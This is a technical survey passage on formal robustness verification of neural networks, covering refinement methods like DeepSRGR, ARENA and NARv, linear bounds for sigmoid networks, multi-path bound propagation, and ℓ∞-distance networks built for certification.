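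Yang and colleagues give an example that does need the second DeepPoly run. Two inputs lie in [−1, 1], the network computes y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5), and the goal is to prove that y₂ > y₁. The first run gives a lower bound of −0.5 for y₂ − y₁, which is too low to prove this. Assuming y₂ ≤ y₁ restricts x₁ to [−1, 0] and x₂ to [−1, −0.667], which narrows the input of the unstable neuron, y₁, from [−2, 2] to [−0.333, 1]. The neuron is still unstable, but its upper line is now much closer to the ReLU graph. The second run raises the lower bound for y₂ − y₁ to 0.25, which completes the proof.

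The method is sound because any real counterexample for class j satisfies every constraint that defines the region, so narrowing the ranges cannot discard it. It is incomplete because the rounds may end with a region that is spurious but not empty. DeepSRGR resembles CEGAR but refines with the constraints of a whole region instead of a single concrete counterexample, which is hard to construct from DeepPoly's output.

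Repeating the rounds doesn't always tighten the result, because DeepPoly can switch to a different lower line when a range changes. For an input range of [−2, 3] it uses y ≥ x, which excludes the point (1, 0). For the smaller range [−2, 1] it uses y ≥ 0, which includes that point again. The researchers could therefore prove only a weak form of convergence, in which the sequence of approximations may jump between a finite number of limits instead of settling on one.

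### Gains and running times

The experiments used fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits. For seven networks and three images each, the researchers searched for the largest distance, measured in the maximum norm, that each tool could verify. DeepSRGR's distance was larger in all 21 cases, by about 10% to 38%, with generally bigger gains on small networks. Eliminating a class took 2.9 rounds on average.

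They then fixed one difficult distance for each of four networks and tried 50 images.

| Network | Distance | Verified by DeepPoly | Verified by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR's average time | DeepSRGR's longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s | 3,384 s |
| 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s | 7,508 s |
| 6 layers of 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s | 23,157 s |
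| 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s | 61,760 s |

DeepSRGR verified 127 of the 200 cases, compared with 72 for DeepPoly, but was much slower. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons each, a DeepPoly run took at most 100 seconds, while DeepSRGR averaged two and a half hours and once took 17 hours. DeepSRGR could run up to 96 processes at once on its server.

Linear programming takes most of this time. In one of the distance tests on that network, DeepPoly left 987 neurons unstable. Each of these neurons and each of the 784 pixels needs one linear program for its minimum and another for its maximum, so the first round against a single rival class requires about 3,500 programs.

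More rounds would not have helped much. The researchers took the 15 images that DeepSRGR had failed to verify on the smallest of the four networks and raised the limit from five rounds to 20, which verified two more. Raising it to 50 verified no others, and in the regions that survived, no neuron changed its status after the ninth round.

DeepSRGR also omits DeepPoly's allowance for floating-point rounding, because sound linear programming was too slow for these networks. Its proofs therefore apply to networks that compute with exact real numbers.

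### Bounding the share of bad inputs

A region that remains after refinement is still useful, because it must contain all the counterexamples for that class. Yang and colleagues used this to verify quantitative robustness, which allows a small share of errors. A network is η-robust at an input if it assigns at least a fraction η of the surrounding input set to the same class as that input.

When DeepSRGR cannot decide, it records the volume of the box of inputs that might contain a counterexample instead of returning "unknown". Adding these volumes over all the rival classes and dividing by the volume of the whole input set gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that cause errors. Unlike an estimate from random samples, this limit is certain. In the one-neuron example, the first round confined any violation to [0.5, 1], a quarter of [−1, 1], so stopping there would still have shown that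 at least 75% of inputs were safe.

The test covered three ACAS Xu networks, five inputs and five distances slightly beyond the largest that DeepPoly could verify. Both tools worked on input sets divided into 32 pieces. DeepSRGR's upper bound on the error share was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of cases, and under a tenth in more than 75%. The comparison favours DeepSRGR somewhat, because the DeepPoly baseline counts any piece it cannot verify as entirely bad, so its bound is either zero or at least 1/32. The networks also have only five input variables, and the experiments did not include image classifiers.

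### ARENA: several classes at once

A team at the National University of Singapore extended DeepSRGR in three ways. Zhong, Ta and Khoo, in *ARENA*, began with the problem that DeepSRGR repeats its linear programs for every rival class. Eliminating two classes together would mean assuming "y₁ ≤ y₂ or y₁ ≤ y₃", and linear programming cannot handle an "or". ARENA replaces the two alternatives with one convex shape that contains both. If no score is negative, for instance, either alternative implies

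y₁ ≤ y₂ + y₃,

which is an ordinary linear constraint. In the paper's three-class example, DeepPoly's lower bound on both margins is −0.2. A single refinement with the combined shape raises both to 0.2 and eliminates both rivals.

The combined shape is looser than the separate assumptions, and computing it becomes very slow as the number of classes grows, so ARENA combines at most five. On an MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons, refining one class at a time verified 26 images, averaging 4,810 seconds each, while refining five at a time verified 23, averaging 1,297 seconds each.

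ARENA's second addition comes from PRIMA, a verifier from ETH Zurich. DeepSRGR encloses each unstable neuron separately, but PRIMA computes constraints that link several neurons in the same layer, which rules out combinations of values that cannot occur together. ARENA does this for groups of three. It also runs each linear program solution through the real network to check whether it is a genuine counterexample, so it can sometimes disprove robustness, which DeepSRGR cannot do.

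The main comparison covered ten networks with up to about 50,000 neurons, trained on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On average, ARENA settled 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR and 16.6% more than PRIMA. Zhong and colleagues had rewritten DeepSRGR from Python into C for this test, so its original language did not put it at a disadvantage. PRIMA verified more images than ARENA on one small network, where it encoded two of the three hidden layers exactly.

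The team also tested ARENA against α,β-CROWN, a complete branch-and-bound verifier that computes CROWN-style bounds on a graphics processor. On five MNIST networks, ARENA proved 328 images robust, while the August 2022 version of α,β-CROWN proved 225 and the November version proved 393. The conference abstract that Zhong (2023) presented in January reports that ARENA outperformed α,β-CROWN, but this was not true of the November version.

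Across all eleven networks in the November test, ARENA settled 665 cases, counting both proofs and counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN settled 939. α,β-CROWN was also faster on every network. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it averaged 456 seconds per image, while ARENA averaged 3,858.

### Merging and splitting neurons

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022), from Shenzhen University and ShanghaiTech, applies CEGAR more literally. Its tool, NARv, builds a smaller network, verifies it, and restores neurons where the result is too coarse.

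NARv first puts the problem in a standard form, with a single output number that must not exceed a constant. The smaller network's output must never be lower than the original's, so if the smaller network's output does not exceed the constant, the original's doesn't either.

To guarantee this, NARv needs to know whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Many neurons do both, through different connections. NARv splits each of these into two copies, one that keeps the connections that raise the output and one that keeps those that lower it. This at most doubles the network. It then shrinks the network with two operations, described here for neurons that raise the output:

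- **Merge** replaces two neurons with one. The new neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, the larger constant, and the sum of the outgoing weights.
- **Freeze** replaces a neuron with its upper bound, a fixed number that NARv can fold into the next layer.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], and the output is 2v₁ + v₂, where

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) and v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2).

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 5. Merging gives 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2), which is 15 there. Freezing v₁ at its upper bound of 2 gives 4 + v₂, which is 7. Merging loses a lot of precision here because the two neurons have very different weights. NARv estimates the precision each operation would lose and picks the operation that loses less.

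An exact solver then checks the small network. If it finds a counterexample that does not hold on the original network, NARv undoes the operations that distorted the output most on that input, until the counterexample disappears. Some merges depend on others, so undoing them in the wrong order could leave a network that no longer bounds the original. A dependency graph records which steps are safe to reverse.

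NARv is sound and complete when its solver is. The team tested it with Marabou and Planet on ACAS Xu, on an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, and on a CIFAR-10 network with 600. These networks are small. NARv reduced verification time by up to 86.3% for Marabou and up to 78.0% for Planet. It was also 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as CEGAR-NN, a 2020 tool by Yizhak Elboher and colleagues based on the same principle. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) continues this work and chooses which neurons to combine by measuring their similarity.

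### Finding counterexamples early

In tools like NARv and CEGAR-NN, each refinement normally requires a call to an exact solver, even when the small network is so crude that false counterexamples are easy to find. CLEVEREST, a 2022 method by a team including Fu Song and Jiaxiang Liu, tries an adversarial attack on the small network first. If the attack finds a counterexample that fails on the original network, the tool can refine without calling the solver. It calls the solver only when the attack finds nothing, so it keeps the guarantees of the underlying verifier. The team built it on CEGAR-NN and tested it on ACAS Xu.

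Eager falsification, which Min Zhang's group at East China Normal University proposed in 2021, reorders a verifier's checks to find counterexamples sooner. Verifying a classifier with ten classes involves nine separate problems, one for each incorrect class, and a single counterexample is enough to show that the network is not robust. The method uses symbolic interval propagation to estimate which incorrect class is most likely to overtake the correct one, and the verifier checks that class first. The group added the method to several existing verifiers, including Neurify and DeepPoly, and a tool in the international competition later reused it. It can save a great deal of time when a network is not robust, but the verifier still has to check every incorrect class when the network is robust.

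DeepSRGR and ARENA must also order the rival classes, and they use opposite orders. DeepSRGR starts with the class that looks easiest to eliminate, because each eliminated class adds a constraint that helps with the next. ARENA starts with the one that looks hardest, so that it can stop early if the proof is going to fail.

### Learning from failed branches

Branch-and-bound verifiers often repeat work. Suppose the search fixes neurons A, B and C as active and finds that no input is compatible with all three. The conflict may be between A and C alone. A verifier that doesn't detect this may later fix A and C as active again, with B inactive, and repeat the same work.

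Solvers for logical formulas avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning. When a branch fails, the solver looks for a small set of decisions that explains the failure, records a rule that they cannot all hold together, and uses the rule to skip other branches. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to neural networks. The team, from ISCAS and the University of Liverpool, used Marabou to check each case and Z3, a general-purpose solver, to manage the learned rules.

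To find a small explanation for a failed branch, DeepCDCL takes the branch's constraints and gives each decision some slack, so the solver can violate it for a penalty. It then removes the slack from the decision that needed the most, solves again, and repeats this until the constraints contradict each other. The decisions without slack are the explanation. This can take longer than the search it is meant to shorten, so DeepCDCL runs it in separate threads while the main search continues, and all the search threads share the rules it finds.

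In one case study on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, DeepCDCL explored 17 states, compared with 179 for Marabou. Both tools ran with 20 threads in the broader tests. On ACAS Xu, DeepCDCL proved 47 more properties than Marabou within the 30-minute limit and found two more counterexamples. It was more than ten times as fast as Marabou on at least 24 problems.

The MNIST results were weaker. The team removed 97 of 567 problems because an ordinary attack could find a counterexample. On the remaining 470, DeepCDCL proved four more properties than Marabou but found six fewer counterexamples. Marabou's threads spread out over the search space, whereas a DeepCDCL thread that enters a branch without a counterexample stays there until it has proved there is none. DeepCDCL also splits input ranges and simplifies some of Marabou's data structures, and the experiments do not separate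 the effects of these changes from the effect of clause learning.

Planet had already used a logic solver on neural networks in a similar way in 2017, and *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) built clause learning into another verifier, NeuralSAT. DeepCDCL's main contribution is the separate learning threads.

### Reusing a proof after the network changes

Developers often change a network after verifying it, for example by retraining it or repairing a fault. The old proof doesn't cover the new network, but much of it may be reusable. According to *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the usual approach in branch-and-bound verifiers is to keep the history of how the verifier split the original problem and use it to choose which cases to examine for the new network, instead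 of splitting from scratch.

Pengfei Yang, Lijun Zhang and others at ISCAS developed an incremental method for exact solvers. Their tool, DeepInc, builds on Reluplex. When the original search closes a branch, DeepInc saves the main features of the solver's state. It then checks whether the same argument closes that branch in the modified network and, if so, does not search the branch again. The method should save the most work after a small change to the weights, when most of the old arguments still hold.

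### Completeness and baselines

The table compares the methods for verifying a network from scratch. DeepInc solves a different problem, since it starts with an earlier proof.

| Method | Complete? | Where the time goes | Baselines it improved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSRGR | No | Linear programs for every input and unstable neuron | DeepPoly |
| ARENA | No | Linear programs and convex shapes | DeepSRGR, PRIMA |
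| NARv | Yes, with a complete solver | Exact solving of smaller networks | Marabou, Planet, CEGAR-NN |
| CLEVEREST | Yes, with a complete solver | Attacks, then exact solving | CEGAR-NN |
| Eager falsification | Only if the underlying verifier is | Ranking the rival classes, then the underlying verifier | The same verifiers without the ranking |
| DeepCDCL | Yes, in principle | Exact search and explaining failed branches | Marabou |

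Only ARENA's experiments included a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on a GPU, and the November 2022 version of that verifier beat ARENA. The other comparisons used CPU-based tools. They show that each idea improves the verifier it was added to, but not that the improved verifier would compete with α,β-CROWN.

Some of these ideas could still help a faster verifier. NARv can work with any sound verifier that returns counterexamples, and DeepCDCL lists adding clause learning to other advanced tools as future work. But a graphics processor already checks each case quickly, so shrinking a network or explaining a failed branch would have to eliminate many cases to be worth the extra time.

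## Linear bounds for curved activation functions and multiple paths

In a ReLU network, DeepPoly loses precision only at unstable neurons. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations are harder to verify because those functions are curved everywhere. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and tanh has the same shape between −1 and 1. A verifier has to enclose the curve between two straight lines at every neuron, so every neuron adds some error. The verifier also has to choose both lines for a sigmoid, whereas for an unstable ReLU the best upper line is fixed and it chooses only the slope of the lower one.

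CROWN already handled such functions in 2018, and later tools chose lines that their developers considered tighter. Zhang, Wu and colleagues at East China Normal University compared three of these tools on 20 sigmoid networks in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022). They measured the certified radius, the largest distance at which a tool can prove robustness. No single rule for choosing lines was best on every network. VeriNet, from Imperial College London, had the largest average radius on 13 networks, and DeepCert, the East China Normal group's own tool, had the largest on the other seven.

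### Why the best lines for one neuron can be wrong for the network

Take a sigmoid neuron whose input x lies in [−2, 2]. Its output lies between 0.119 and 0.881. Two reasonable upper lines are

A: y ≤ 0.204x + 0.527

B: y ≤ 0.105x + 0.671.

Line A passes through the left end of the curve and touches it again near x = 0.92. Line B is the tangent at the right end. The matching lower lines are mirror images, 0.204x + 0.473 for A and 0.105x + 0.329 for B. Line A looks much better because the area between it and the curve is 0.11, compared with 0.68 for B. VeriNet and DeepCert both use line A here.

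Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the goal is to prove that

z = 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂)

is always positive. This is true, since the minimum of z is 0.33. With the A lines, the computed lower bound is −0.08 and the proof fails. With the B lines it is 0.16 and the proof succeeds. (The example reproduces one by Zhang and colleagues, who print 0.177 for the B lines, apparently because they rounded the coefficients.)

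This is because z is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1. At that point, the first sigmoid has an input of −2 and a weight of 7, so its lower line must be accurate at the left end, as B's is. The second sigmoid has an input of 0, where A's upper line is closer to the curve. Using B for the first neuron and A for the second raises the bound to 0.31.

### When "provably tightest" holds

Zhang and colleagues therefore defined tightness for the whole network. A choice of lines is network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a larger lower bound or a smaller upper bound on any output. Finding such lines is generally a non-convex optimization problem and impractical, but the researchers identified two cases where it is feasible.

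One is a network with a single hidden layer. The problem is then convex, and a gradient search over the points where the lines touch the curve can solve it. This search finds the mixed choice in the example above.

The other case allows any number of layers but restricts the weights:

- In the first layer, all the weights leaving a given input have the same sign.
- In every later layer, no weight is negative.

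For these networks, a fixed rule is enough. The team's tool, NeWise, compares the slopes of the curve at the two ends of the input range [l, u] with the slope of the chord joining them:

1. If the chord is steeper than the curve at l but less steep than at u, the chord is the upper line and the tangent at l is the lower line.
2. If the chord is steeper than the curve at u but less steep than at l, the tangent at u is the upper line and the chord is the lower line.
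3. If the chord is steeper than the curve at both ends, the tangent at u is the upper line and the tangent at l is the lower line.

The range [−2, 2] falls under the third rule, which gives the B lines. In all three cases, the upper line meets the curve at u and the lower line meets it at l, so the neuron's computed output range is exact.

Under the theorem's conditions, every neuron reaches its minimum at the same corner of the input box, so plain interval analysis already gives the exact range of each output. Linear bounds are still useful for robustness, which depends on the difference between two class scores, because they track how both scores depend on the same inputs. But subtracting one score from another introduces negative weights, so the theorem does not guarantee the best bound on that difference.

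In the experiments, NeWise had the largest average radius on all 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights. On a Fashion MNIST network (small pictures of clothing) with four layers of 100 neurons, its radius was 0.0312, compared with 0.0194 for the next-best method, at about 3 seconds per image. On an MNIST convolutional network with 12,300 neurons, it was 0.0968 compared with 0.0788, at about 6 seconds. The 251% improvement reported in the abstract compares the standard deviations of the radii across images, not the average radii. Restricting the weights also lowers accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 networks with non-negative weights classified only about 40% of test images correctly.

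Among ordinary networks with mixed weights, NeWise had the largest radius on all 11 convolutional networks, usually by less than 6%. On the nine fully connected networks, its radius was 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet. The researchers suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to behave monotonically because they reuse weights across a layer.

### DualApp: using samples to choose the lines

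Beyond the first layer, all these rules fit lines to an over-estimate of each neuron's input range, and lines that fit the over-estimate well may fit the true range poorly. Loose lines then widen the estimated ranges in the next layer, which makes the lines there looser still. Computing the true ranges would be as hard as the original verification problem.

*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the true range of values reaching each neuron from the inside as well as the outside. It runs 1,000 random inputs from the permitted set through the network and records the smallest and largest value that reaches each neuron. This inner range lies within the true range, which lies within the outer range from the usual analysis. The tool uses the inner range to choose a candidate line and the outer range to check whether that line is safe to use.

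Suppose a neuron deep in the network has the outer range [−2, 2], and the samples reach [−1.2, 1.2]. For the upper line, DualApp proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the tangent at the top of the inner range, x = 1.2, which is y = 0.178x + 0.555.
2. It checks that this line stays above the curve on the whole outer range. At x = −2 the line is at 0.199 and the curve at 0.119, so the line is sound.
3. It keeps the line. By symmetry, the lower line is y = 0.178x + 0.445.

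NeWise would use line B. At x = −1.2, the curve is at 0.231, DualApp's line is at 0.342, and B is at 0.545. DualApp's line is lower than B for every x below about 1.6, so B is better only if the true range extends beyond that.

If the samples had reached only 0.5, the tangent there would pass below the curve at x = −2 and would be unsound. DualApp would then use line A instead, which passes through the left end of the outer range. Poor sampling can therefore loosen the bounds but cannot make them unsound.

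A second version replaces the samples with one gradient step up and one down for each neuron. It gave larger radii than sampling but took longer.

The table shows average radii over 100 images for some of the sigmoid networks, computed with the sampling version. The last column gives the average time for the other tools.

| Network | Neurons | DualApp | NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet | DualApp's time | Other tools' time |
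|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 510 | 0.0063 | 0.0058 | 0.0061 | 0.0062 | 7.1 s | 0.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 8,690 | 0.0582 | 0.0570 | 0.0539 | 0.0543 | 14.7 s | 1.0 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 6 layers | 12,300 | 0.0645 | 0.0624 | 0.0590 | 0.0588 | 25.1 s | 4.9 s |
| Fashion MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | about 14,600 | 0.1412 | 0.1455 | 0.1245 | 0.1238 | 37.4 s | 13.2 s |
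| CIFAR-10, 3 layers of 700 | 2,110 | 0.0043 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 32.7 s | 10.9 s |

The largest improvement Wu and colleagues report for DualApp, 71%, is over the weakest rival, RobustVerifier. Compared with the best rival on each of the 17 sigmoid networks, DualApp did 0.2% to 4.2% better on 15, 19% better on one and 3% worse on one.

The 19% gain is doubtful. It comes from an eight-layer MNIST network on which DualApp reached a radius of 0.1141 and NeWise is listed at 0.0956. The NeWise paper gives its own tool 0.1191, which would put NeWise ahead. Both papers appear to use the same network, since their radii for the other three tools agree. DualApp's main strength is that it stays close to or ahead of the best rival on both convolutional and fully connected networks, whereas NeWise does well only on convolutional ones.

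### Several paths through a ReLU network

Zheng, Shi and Liu (2022) at Shenzhen University applied a related idea to ReLU networks in *Multi-path Back-propagation for Neural Network Verification*. For an unstable ReLU, the line y = λx is a valid lower bound for any λ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly picks λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the upper and lower bounds, and carries a single set of lines back to the inputs. The Shenzhen method repeats this back-substitution with several choices of λ. Each repetition is called a path, although all paths pass through the whole network and differ only in their lines. At each neuron, the method keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound from all the paths.

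For example, let x lie in [−2, 2], let a = ReLU(x), and let the next layer compute p = a and q = 2a − x. (A stable neuron can carry x forward.) Both p and q are never negative. DeepPoly's path uses a ≥ 0, which puts p in [0, 2] but q in [−2, 2]. A path with λ = ½ uses a ≥ ½x, which puts q in [0, 2] but p in [−1, 2]. Either path alone leaves one neuron in the next layer unstable, but keeping the better range for each shows that both are stable. All the paths then continue from these narrower ranges, so the gain can build up over the layers, which would not happen if two verifiers ran separately and only their final answers were compared.

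Zheng's master's thesis, *The Research and Application of Multi-path Method in Neural Network Verification*, proves that the multi-path result is at least as precise as the result from any one path. The proof assumes that each path's slope is fixed, so it does not strictly cover DeepPoly, which can switch slopes when a range narrows. However, the multi-path tool never did worse than DeepPoly in the reported tests.

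Those tests used three paths: DeepPoly's own, λ = 0 and λ = 1. The table shows how many of 100 images each tool verified at one distance.

| Network | Distance | DeepPoly | Three paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 layers of 50 | 0.015 | 71 | 76 |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 80 | 0.015 | 79 | 82 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 50 | 0.015 | 49 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 100 | 0.0035 | 30 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers of 200 | 0.0035 | 35 | 47 |
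| CIFAR-10, 16 layers of 250 | 0.0035 | 14 | 16 |

On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the average radius rose by 25% to 30%. Running time grows in proportion to the number of paths. For one ACAS Xu network and input, computing the radius took 6.4 seconds with DeepPoly, 20.8 seconds with three paths and 72.9 seconds with ten. The radius levelled off at seven paths.

Zheng also compared the method with LP-ALL, which solves linear programs at every neuron and gives the tightest bounds possible when each ReLU is enclosed separately. On 20 MNIST problems, LP-ALL's radius was on average 0.0050 larger than DeepPoly's, and each radius took about 41 hours to compute. With three paths, the radius was 0.0023 larger than DeepPoly's and took about seven minutes.

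Paths are independent at each neuron, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. The team's second tool, MpBP, does this with four paths. It extends auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library inside α,β-CROWN, according to ZhengYeah's project page *MpBP*. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 280,000 neurons, MpBP verified 61 of 100 images at distance 0.001, compared with 56 for auto_LiRPA's single path. On a Tiny ImageNet network with about 470,000 neurons, MpBP verified 27 and auto_LiRPA 25. MpBP was slightly slower.

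### Optimizing the slopes

*Fast and Complete* introduced α-CROWN, a more thorough search than trying a few values of λ. It gives each unstable neuron its own adjustable slope and improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. Each Shenzhen path instead applies one rule or one value of λ to the whole network, which Zheng names as a limitation.

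Published comparisons disagree about which approach is more precise. In the 2022 article, Zheng and colleagues report that multiple paths were more precise on MNIST than Optimized LiRPA, a tool that optimizes slopes. The later thesis reports that α-CROWN was more precise than multiple paths, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, treat "α-CROWN" and "Optimized LiRPA" as equivalent names. The outcome may depend on how many gradient steps the optimizer takes.

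The thesis allowed α-CROWN 30 steps on an MNIST network with 800 hidden neurons. For one image, the radii were 0.020 for α-CROWN, 0.019 for MpBP and 0.016 for GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. Zheng says the usual gap between α-CROWN and MpBP is 0.01 to 0.02, which does not fit this example and may be a decimal error. α-CROWN averaged 179 seconds per radius and MpBP averaged 2.17 seconds.

Gradient ascent also works for sigmoid and tanh, where the verifier can adjust the points at which the lines touch the curve. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports both functions. According to Ladner and colleagues, it optimizes the bounds on intermediate layers and on the output together. If the bounds are still too loose, an extension called GenBaB lets α,β-CROWN branch on curved activations as well as on ReLUs. Each piece of a split sigmoid is still curved, unlike the pieces of a split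 ReLU, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron several times.

Neither of the East China Normal papers compares its tool with α-CROWN, so their results do not show whether well-chosen fixed lines can match optimized ones. However, fixed lines need no iteration and could give an optimizer a better starting point.

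## Networks designed or trained to be easy to certify

Verification normally starts with a network that is already trained. A developer who hasn't trained the network yet can choose a design or training method that makes it easy to verify with a simple certificate. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but researchers have also applied the idea to quantized networks and neural controllers.

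The usual measure of success is certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness within the chosen radius. The network must also classify the image correctly. Researchers report it alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.

The standard approach is interval training. For each training image, the program computes the range of every class score over the permitted inputs, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case that these ranges allow. This favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. Interval training also causes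 a large loss of accuracy on unperturbed images.

### A neuron that measures distance

Liwei Wang's group at Peking University changed the neuron itself. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum and activation function with

u(x) = ‖x − w‖ + b,

where ‖·‖ is the maximum norm (written ℓ∞ in the title), w is a weight vector and b is a constant. The neuron measures how far its input is from w in the coordinate where they differ most.

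This neuron is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. By the triangle inequality,

u(x) − u(x′) = ‖x − w‖ − ‖x′ − w‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖,

and swapping x and x′ gives the same limit in the other direction. The limit holds for every neuron in a layer, so it holds for the layer's largest change, and therefore for any stack of such layers. This avoids the enormous Lipschitz bounds that the DeepSymbol team found for large ordinary networks.

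The last layer has one neuron per class, and a class's score is the negative of that neuron's output. As in the DeepSymbol team's Lipschitz method, the certified radius follows from the margin m between the top two scores. Moving the input by r changes each score by at most r, so the margin shrinks by at most 2r and the predicted class cannot change for any r below m/2.

For example, take a one-layer network with two inputs, two classes and no constants. Class A has weights (0.1, 0.9), class B has weights (0.8, 0.3), and the input is (0.2, 0.7). The distance to A is the larger of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.2. The distance to B is the larger of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.6. The scores are −0.2 and −0.6, so the margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is half that, 0.2. In this case the certificate is exact, because changing each coordinate by 0.2 can give (0.4, 0.5), where both distances are 0.4 and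 the classes tie.

Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, without bound propagation or case splitting. The method is sound but incomplete, since an image whose margin is too small to certify may still be robust.

### Why the first networks trained poorly

A distance neuron is hard to train because its output depends on only one coordinate at a time. The gradient, which is used to adjust the weights during training, is zero for the weights of all the other coordinates. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network directly, less than 1% of its parameters changed in a full pass through the data.

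They therefore began with a smoother distance,

(|x₁ − w₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − w₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p),

to which every coordinate contributes. They started at p = 8, raised p gradually to 1,000, and finished with the true maximum. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the resulting network had 56.80% clean accuracy and 33.30% certified accuracy. Adding a small ordinary network on top, certified with intervals, raised certified accuracy to 35.42% but lowered clean accuracy to 50.80%.

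Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* how to build a two-layer distance network that certifies every image in its training set. The first layer has one neuron per training image, with that image as its weights, and the second layer finds the distance to the nearest image of each class. If images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, every training image has a certified radius of at least r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. This nearest-neighbour classifier may do badly on new images, but it shows that the distance neuron did not limit training.

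The smoothing caused the problem, because a layer with d inputs that uses the smoother distance has a Lipschitz constant of up to d^(1/p) instead of 1. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, these factors multiply to about 568, so a large margin early in training is almost no evidence of robustness. The original loss function penalised each image whose margin fell below a target, and only 1.62% of the training images had reached that target by the end of training. For nearly all the others, training just raised the average margin, regardless of the radius.

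The team's new loss starts with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which needs no target. As p rises, the weight on cross-entropy falls to zero, leaving a margin penalty that does not train the network to correct images it still misclassifies. With the same architecture, certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%.

### What ordinary Lipschitz networks cannot represent

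Researchers had tried for years to build 1-Lipschitz networks from ordinary layers by limiting each neuron's weights to a total absolute value of 1 and using a 1-Lipschitz activation such as ReLU. These networks did badly in the maximum norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains this weakness using Boolean functions, which map zeros and ones to a zero or a one.

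The OR function shows the difficulty. Its value is 0 if all d inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. Any two different points with 0/1 coordinates are a distance of 1 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier could have a certified radius of ½ at each of them. An ordinary Lipschitz network cannot come close:

1. Start with all inputs at 0. Switch on each input separately, and add up the sizes of the d changes this causes in a given neuron.
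2. For an input neuron the total is 1, because only one of the switches affects it. A weighted sum whose absolute weights total at most 1 cannot raise this total, and neither can the activation. The total is therefore at most 1 for every neuron in the network.
3. With two output scores, the d changes in the gap between them total at most 2. At least one switch changes the gap by no more than 2/d.
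4. That switch must still reverse the classification. At one of the two points the margin is therefore at most 1/d, and the certified radius is at most 1/(2d).

With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, the limit is about 0.0006. Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, including AND and majority vote. Adding layers or changing the activation function does not raise the limit.

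Taking a maximum avoids the limit, because switching on any single input raises the maximum from 0 to 1. A distance neuron can compute the maximum of its inputs if every weight and the constant are set to −c, for a large enough c. Two layers of distance neurons can represent any Boolean function.

An earlier design, GroupSort, also avoids the limit by sorting values within a layer. But its practical version sorts only pairs of values, and the team proved that this version needs a depth proportional to d to represent all Boolean functions of d inputs. Its certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 was 2%.

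The theorem covers only networks whose layers are each 1-Lipschitz. The researchers note that an ordinary network with a more careful Lipschitz bound might escape it, but certification would take longer.

### SortNet

The same 2022 paper introduced SortNet, which uses all the coordinates instead of only the largest. A SortNet neuron adds a constant to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. It is still 1-Lipschitz, because changing each input by at most r changes each sorted value by at most r, and the weights total at most 1.

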